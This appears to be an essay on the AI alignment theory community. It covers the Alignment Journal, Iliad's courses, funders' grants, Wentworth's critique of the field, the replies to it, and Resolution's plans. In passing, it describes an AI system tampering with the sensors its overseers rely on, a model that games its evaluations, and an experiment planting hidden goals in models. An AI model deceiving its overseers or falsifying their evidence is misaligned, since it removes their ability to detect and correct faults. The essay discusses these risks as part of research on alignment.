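To avoid assigning reviewers at random, the journal lists manuscripts under review on its website and lets researchers nominate themselves. An editor still decides whether a volunteer is qualified. This should help the journal find reviewers who care about a paper, but in a field this small the same few specialists may review one another's work. For example, the obvious expert on the board for a manuscript on singular learning theory is Murfet, whose own organisation works on little else. The journal provides for an ombudsman from its advisory board to handle complaints against editors.

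The journal announced its board around the start of September 2026. By then it had editors and rules but was just beginning to collect papers. It was inviting only selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

### The Intensive and the Fellowship

In 2026 Iliad also began to train researchers who could write for the journal, through a taught course called the Iliad Intensive and a period of supervised research called the Iliad Fellowship. Both developed from a pilot residency that Iliad had run with PIBBSS, a fellowship programme. Principles of Intelligence is the parent organisation of both PIBBSS and Iliad, and it sponsors the journal. Iliad hopes eventually to help start new research groups like Timaeus and Simplex.

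The standard Intensive takes four weeks, with one module on each of 20 working days. Students attend from ten until six and spend about six and a half of those hours on lectures, papers, discussions, mathematical exercises and some coding. The course resembles ARENA, an established programme that trains engineers for alignment research, but has more mathematics and less code. On the day for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, students could choose between a theoretical problem sheet and ARENA's introduction.

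Iliad mainly looks for mathematical expertise, usually from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. *Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs* gives the criterion as "estimated mathematical strength". This partly addresses John Wentworth's complaint about whom the field recruits. For the more selective Fellowship, Iliad wants the kind of person who would have a doctorate in one of these subjects or be working towards one, but it doesn't require the degree.

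In April 2026 the Intensive accepted 16 of 40 applicants. One prospective applicant had taken undergraduate courses in calculus and probability and had studied linear algebra and real analysis alone. Iliad replied that this would probably have been enough for the April group, but that the standard might rise. The first course was therefore open to able beginners, and it will take years to learn how many of them become researchers.

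Iliad then expanded quickly. It scheduled monthly Intensives from August to November, alternating between Berkeley and London, and a Fellowship in London from 7 September to 4 December. It later added three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, each with a choice of London or the San Francisco Bay Area (Iliad, 2026). It did so because "timelines are short", so the sooner new people joined the field, the better, and because of the number and quality of its applicants.

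MIRI had started from the same premise and withdrawn from theory. Iliad's decision to train more theorists makes sense if new researchers can contribute within months, if timelines turn out longer than feared, or if AI systems soon do much of the research and need people who can direct and check it.

### What funders said about theory, and what they paid for

Papers, course places and grants measure activity, not progress on alignment. A funder's stated reasons are a better guide to how outsiders judge the research, and the fullest statement comes from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical AI safety research. It divided the field into 21 areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger.

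Open Philanthropy accepted the basic argument for theory. Engineers trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets because they have validated theories of how these work, and Open Philanthropy wanted something similar for AI. It expected many current safety techniques to fail once systems could completely outsmart their overseers, and thought that trusting such systems seemed to require fundamental research. It recognised that this research often takes many years or even decades to become useful. But it thought there might be enough time if AI took many years to become dangerously superhuman, if society decided to slow it down, or if AI assistants sped up the theory.

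Open Philanthropy was more cautious about what to fund. *TAIS RFP* (2025), its detailed guide to the call, advises researchers to answer questions about today's language models by experiment wherever possible. It reserves theory for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as whether any input would make a model misbehave when there are far too many inputs to test. The guide marks work on estimating the probability of very rare failures with a star, at least for people with strong theoretical backgrounds. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to build on a study co-written by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center.

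Work on why networks learn some solutions rather than others received neither a star nor a dagger. One suggested project was to investigate how real deep learning differs from the idealised limits of singular learning theory, the weakness Vaintrob and other critics had identified. Applicants also had to check that real networks don't commonly violate their theoretical claims.

Open Philanthropy marked research into the nature of agency, the core of agent foundations, with a dagger. It wrote that the topic had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". MIRI's leaders held a similar view when they stopped sponsoring their own team. Open Philanthropy added, however, that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Its high bar therefore reflects the limits of its evaluators as well as the record of the research. A journal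 that could certify good work in agent foundations might help with this difficulty.

Open Philanthropy's grants broadly fit these preferences. In January 2025, it recommended two grants totalling $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus (Good Ventures, *Timaeus*, 2025). The stated reason was the potential of singular learning theory to explain how training data and network design determine a model's behaviour in new situations, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". A list of grants from Open Philanthropy in mid-2025 also includes $1,650,000 to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory.

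The same list shows $200,000 to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, for an "AI Safety Conference". This was for ODYSSEY, and a later copy of the grants database lists two grants totalling $326,630. If at least 100 people attended, that is at most about $3,300 each. Open Philanthropy classed the award as capacity building, whereas it made the Timaeus and Texas grants under its programme on risks from advanced AI. This category suggests that it was paying to bring people together rather than endorsing a research agenda, but the entry gives only a title, a category and an amount, and doesn't explain the reasons for the award.

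The other major source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which in 2025 recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, make $34.3 million in grants. Each evaluator estimated how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and the fund combined these estimates to set the recommended amounts. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists most of the recommendations, including several for theorists and theory groups but none for ILIAD.

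| Recipient | Amount recommended | Part conditional on matching donations |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Intelligence (PIBBSS) | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | None |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) | $244,000 | None |
| James Payor | $202,000 | None |
| CORAL | $140,000 | None |

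Excluding Principles of Intelligence, whose work is broader, these grants total about $1.7 million, or 5 per cent of the round. A wider definition of theory would raise the share. Several independent theorists received more than Demski could plausibly have raised through small monthly pledges. Bourgon and Soares of MIRI were two of the six evaluators on the main panel, which contributed $634,000 to the last six recipients in the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not break down the panel's figures by person, so the figures don't show whether either man had become more hopeful about theory.

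The fund later gave the Alignment Journal supplementary support. Most of the journal's first-year funding came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors. NTT Research provided in-kind support.

It is less clear who pays for the rest of Iliad's work. Iliad did not name a backer for the 2024 conference in its account of the first Proceedings, or for its 2026 courses when it announced them. Each student on an Intensive receives $5,000 for travel and housing, and each Fellow in the autumn cohort receives $6,000 a month. If the four Intensives from August to November were each as large as April's, their allowances alone would cost $320,000, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's two grants for the whole of ODYSSEY.

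## Should theorists work apart from empirical researchers?

In December 2024, about four months after the first ILIAD, John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that most alignment researchers were working on the wrong problems, and that people able to tackle the right ones should form a mostly separate community. ILIAD was his example of how such a community might begin.

### Wentworth's explanation and remedy

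Wentworth compared the field to a drunk who loses his keys in a park and searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thought researchers were choosing problems they could solve over problems that might decide whether humanity survives. He knew many would disagree, referred them to earlier posts, and used the essay to explain how researchers had come to make this choice.

His main explanation is that the field selects for researchers who can show results. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each with a few months' funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays and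 funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob has results, but it is very hard to measure whether they make humanity safer.

This effect can be large even if everyone acts sensibly. Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and anyone without results after a year leaves. If 5 of those on hard problems and 80 of those on easy ones get results, the share of the field working on hard problems falls from half to about 6 per cent. The same would happen if the easy problems were the right ones, as Wentworth acknowledged, so although selection could explain how a field goes wrong, it isn't evidence that this one has.

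He called his other mechanism "flinching away". Carol is also working on eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. Some faults would then be invisible, and the usual cycle of finding and fixing them would break down. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensor feedback, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. She then finds a justification, perhaps that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thought that if someone argued her out of this justification, she would find another. That makes his claim hard to refute, because it doesn't distinguish a good reason for working on an easier problem from an excuse.

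Wentworth's remedy was to recruit people who could see a way into the hard problems, since they would have no need to avoid them. He thought recruits needed roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, but not the credentials, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He mainly blamed recruitment through student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought these clubs mostly brought in fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. Iliad's later preference for mathematically strong students follows part of this advice.

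He wanted the new recruits to keep mostly to themselves because they would also need colleagues who rewarded progress on hard problems. He had seen a little of this at ILIAD, where people had ideas about how to approach the core problems and wanted to talk to others who did. He added that people other than theorists could make progress too.

### The replies

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one of ILIAD's organisers, was flattered but uneasy that the conference was being pulled into an "alignment culture war". He agreed that mathematical research was neglected and might be crucial, but thought it silly to dismiss all other work. He considered research on debate vitally important, and suspected that alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. He thought theory might come too late or never produce results, while ordinary methods succeeded. If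 theory did succeed, he expected that it would be through engaging with fairly mundane engineering. He also feared that antagonising empirical researchers would make it harder to win support for agent foundations.

Adam Shai, who helped to find belief states in transformers, argued that dissenters like himself should show what is wrong with the mainstream approach or do better. He valued turning ideas into experiments or working models both to persuade others and to check himself, because it is easy to be taken in by a beautiful idea. He warned critics of the mainstream against settling into the role of outsiders who talk about interesting things but make no real progress.

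Someone who later reviewed Wentworth's essay said that Vanessa Kosoy liked it. But Gietelink Oldenziel credited Kosoy with pointing out that an attitude of isolation was not new around MIRI. Another participant in the discussion accepted that empirical work was valuable but argued that one more researcher would now add more in theory, where far fewer people worked. This is a good reason to fund theorists, but it doesn't imply that they should work apart from empirical researchers.

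A more pessimistic commenter, who believed that alignment faced several decisive obstacles, defended Wentworth. The commenter had explained the obstacles to tens or hundreds of newcomers and watched nearly all of them choose research that the commenter expected these obstacles to defeat. Gietelink Oldenziel's plea for humility offered little to someone in that position. Another participant said that people in the criticised fields understood the difficulty very well, but the commenter didn't believe it, and neither side had a test of understanding that the other would accept.

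The essay still divided readers a year later, in LessWrong's review of posts from 2024. One reviewer gave it −4, saying that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, such as the technical background of researchers in MATS, a large alignment training programme. The reviewer also thought that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation, and that most of the essay was a complaint about other people's taste. Another reviewer gave it +4, praising its account of flinching and its criticism of recruitment, but thought that people with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

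### Ngo's history of the field

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, supported much of Wentworth's diagnosis with a history of the field. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of posts, he argued that alignment researchers had given up the search for deep scientific concepts in favour of improving existing systems.

One of Ngo's examples is scalable oversight. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a method for it. Ngo thinks the theory then lost its connection with what they built, which was reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. It later helped make ChatGPT useful. Ngo sees little difference between their engineering and what someone interested only in capabilities would have done. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much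 the same effect without the technique. Ngo doubts this, because OpenAI's raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to one with 175 billion trained without it.

Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He now works in it and admits that this gives him a personal stake, though he was fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in AI safety. He also concedes that Christiano's side was right about something important, because developers have come much closer to human-level AI by scaling up neural networks, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

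Ngo replies that people may still need to understand intelligence to align a system, even if they can build it without that understanding. He wants to use agent foundations to align neural networks built in the ordinary way. One of his readers doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a theory like those in physics. Another, an early contributor to agent foundations, called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy without much connection to the AI systems now under development.

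These arguments turn on three questions that evidence could help to answer.

### Can work on present models reach the hard problems?

If it can, theorists have much to gain from working with people who experiment on models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. Some researchers have found the trend very reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

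However, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* also warns that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. Robustness against deliberate attacks, for example, remains unsolved. The trend was also measured with tests that people know how to grade. Carol's problem starts when the evidence is unreliable, and a model that had learned to tamper with that evidence might score very well.

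The commenter who spoke of decisive obstacles had another objection, which also applies to some of the theory at ILIAD. This commenter thought that interpretability and singular learning theory describe networks at too low a level to explain what a mind wants, just as following a calculator's transistors is a worse way to learn arithmetic than studying what it does with numbers. Another participant replied that the low level matters for safety, because an AI system that understood it better than people did could exploit the difference. The commenter answered that no amount of low-level knowledge would stop such an adversary, so the aim should be a system that doesn't want to exploit anything. On this view, the important division is between theories of minds and theories of mechanisms, and ILIAD's programme includes both.

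The number of people working directly on the hardest version of the problem depends on what counts as direct work. *PSA*, a 2026 post, argues that most people in AI safety are not trying to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its short list of exceptions includes the Alignment Research Center and parts of Google DeepMind. One reader who considered the Alignment Research Center's work among the most promising still thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. The reader thought better measurement and scientific understanding might turn out to be most of what the field needs.

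An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could train models with a planted secret, such as a hidden goal or a habit of falsifying one sensor, and ask a second team to find it. The second team would develop its method on weak models and then apply it, unchanged, to much stronger ones. Theorists would predict beforehand where the method would fail. If it kept working through several large increases in capability, it would be harder to call such work streetlighting. If it failed where the theorists had predicted, the obstacles they describe would seem real. Some doubt would remain, since nobody can safely run this test on a system able to defeat every check.

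### Does separation protect good work or shield it from correction?

Outsiders can reject an idea because it doesn't fit their vocabulary. Ngo (2026) recalls in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that machine learning researchers once saw even giving an AI system an instruction in ordinary language as a mistake, since they expected designers to set goals through a reward function. Millions of people now do this every day. Ngo considers the effort to make alignment fit the concepts of machine learning, including his own part in it, a significant mistake.

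Ngo makes a similar complaint about funding. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million, various university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. An Open Philanthropy staff member explained that agent foundations had little support among AI researchers. Ngo objects that many of those researchers did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously, so their lack of interest was weak evidence about the value of the work. This is a fair criticism of that reason, though agent foundations could still have been a poor investment.

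Separation can also hinder theorists. Demski thought that secrecy at MIRI had slowed his research by depriving it of feedback. Rif A. Saurous, a reviewer for the ILIAD Proceedings, gave another example in a comment that Ngo reproduces. From 1997 to 2002, Saurous was a graduate student in an MIT group that worked on learning theory. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, visited and showed them impressive results, but they failed when they tried to train such networks themselves. They retreated to methods that were easier to train and had better theory, and each advantage seemed to confirm the other. About a decade later, faster hardware and other researchers' results showed how wrong they had been. The group was on friendly terms with LeCun, but talking to him had not been enough, and they needed to get his experiments working.

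Theorists, too, can choose problems because they are easy to study rather than because they matter. Ngo notes that, until recently, almost all reinforcement learning theory dealt with problems small enough to list every situation in a table, because theorists could prove more about them. A separate community of theorists might reward that kind of choice even more. One of Ngo's readers cited the steam engine, which came more than a century before thermodynamics, as evidence that theory often has to wait for engineering. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine drew on research into heat by his friend Joseph Black, but accepted that the science had also depended on progress in engineering. Watt and Black's friendship gives little support for keeping theorists apart from engineers.

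In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, founded Sequent Research with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus, including Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland. The organisation, since renamed Resolution, tried to be independent without being isolated. Its founders stayed outside the AI companies because they thought most safety research there had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found that alignment was harder than people hoped. Irving was one of the researchers in Ngo's story about scalable oversight, so he had seen from the inside how a company's priorities can shape a research programme.

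But Resolution combines theory with experiment. Its founders want asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low given enough of some resource, such as data or training time. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to supply the missing ones. It plans to prove results under stated assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Because every such theory is a simplification, its founders say experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof.

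They also expect different theories to fill one another's gaps. Singular learning theory might show when in training an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be, which debate might specify. In turn, researchers could use a theory of learning to work out whether gradient descent would ever find the honest strategy that makes debate safe. The founders want these specialists in one organisation because time may be short, and groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only six times in three years.

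Resolution later received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The grant includes $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The total is about four times what the funder offered in its 2025 call for proposals, and about a hundred times its two grants to Timaeus that year. The grant suggests that a major funder will pay for theory on a large scale when the theorists also run experiments. It is much weaker evidence of the funder's view of agent foundations, which Resolution's founders list as one of many areas that interest them.

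A large organisation may weaken the smaller ones around it. Resolution's founders admit they may hire the experienced people whom other new groups need, and they don't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. To preserve some variety, they intend to give each research director substantial control over topics, hiring and culture. In a few years, Wentworth's fear of absorption would look justified if these teams had all moved towards whatever improved current models, and Shai's warning would look justified if the independent theorists had produced few results that anyone outside their circle could check or use.

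### Is there time, and will AI do the theory?

MIRI gave up on theory largely because it expected the research to come too late. Resolution's founders also think superintelligence may arrive within a few years, but they hope AI can speed up the research. At their launch they pointed to an AI system's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

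They also pointed to coding agents, which had improved so quickly since late 2025 that automated experiments were now feasible. They expected AI to get further with theory than without it, because theory helps researchers better judge which automated work is promising. They valued one proof at about a thousand experiments, and thought that even an argument short of a proof could replace hundreds.

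But mathematicians had already stated the Erdős problem. Alignment theorists often have no agreed statement to prove, and Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A computer can check that a theorem follows from a definition of "goal", but not whether the definition captures what people fear about an AI system's goals.

Choosing what to define, prove or test takes judgement, which researchers acquire through long experience and close mentoring. Resolution's founders believe that machines can acquire it too, but said at their launch that models certainly did not yet have it to the same degree as the best human researchers. When a project depends on this judgement, they expect some of an AI system's mistakes to be very hard to catch. They therefore plan to start with people and models working back and forth to gradually build up a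 large piece of research. The system behind the Erdős result, by contrast, ran by itself on a large set of well-defined problems. The founders' view of the models' judgement is an informed impression rather than a measurement, and it could soon be out of date.

Resolution hopes to compensate for poor judgement by checking ideas with both experiments and theory. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are sound. An experiment that passes every sound idea and one in ten of the others would leave 109, about 9 per cent of them sound. If a theoretical check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 20 would remain, half of them sound. If both checks missed the same flaws, the second would remove no more of the bad ones. This is an argument for theorists and experimenters to work together, and it becomes stronger as AI produces more ideas than people can read.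 Even so, Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time. Ngo thinks building automated alignment researchers is so similar to advancing AI capabilities that it could repeat the mistake he sees in the field's past.

Researchers could test a model's judgement by giving it only the papers published before a certain date, asking which approaches deserved more work, and comparing its choices with what later succeeded. They would need to make sure the model had not learned the answers in training. If models did well, a small community of human theorists would matter less, however it was organised. If models could prove hard theorems but chose badly among research ideas, people who can find the right definitions would become more valuable, because each good definition would give the models theorems worth proving.
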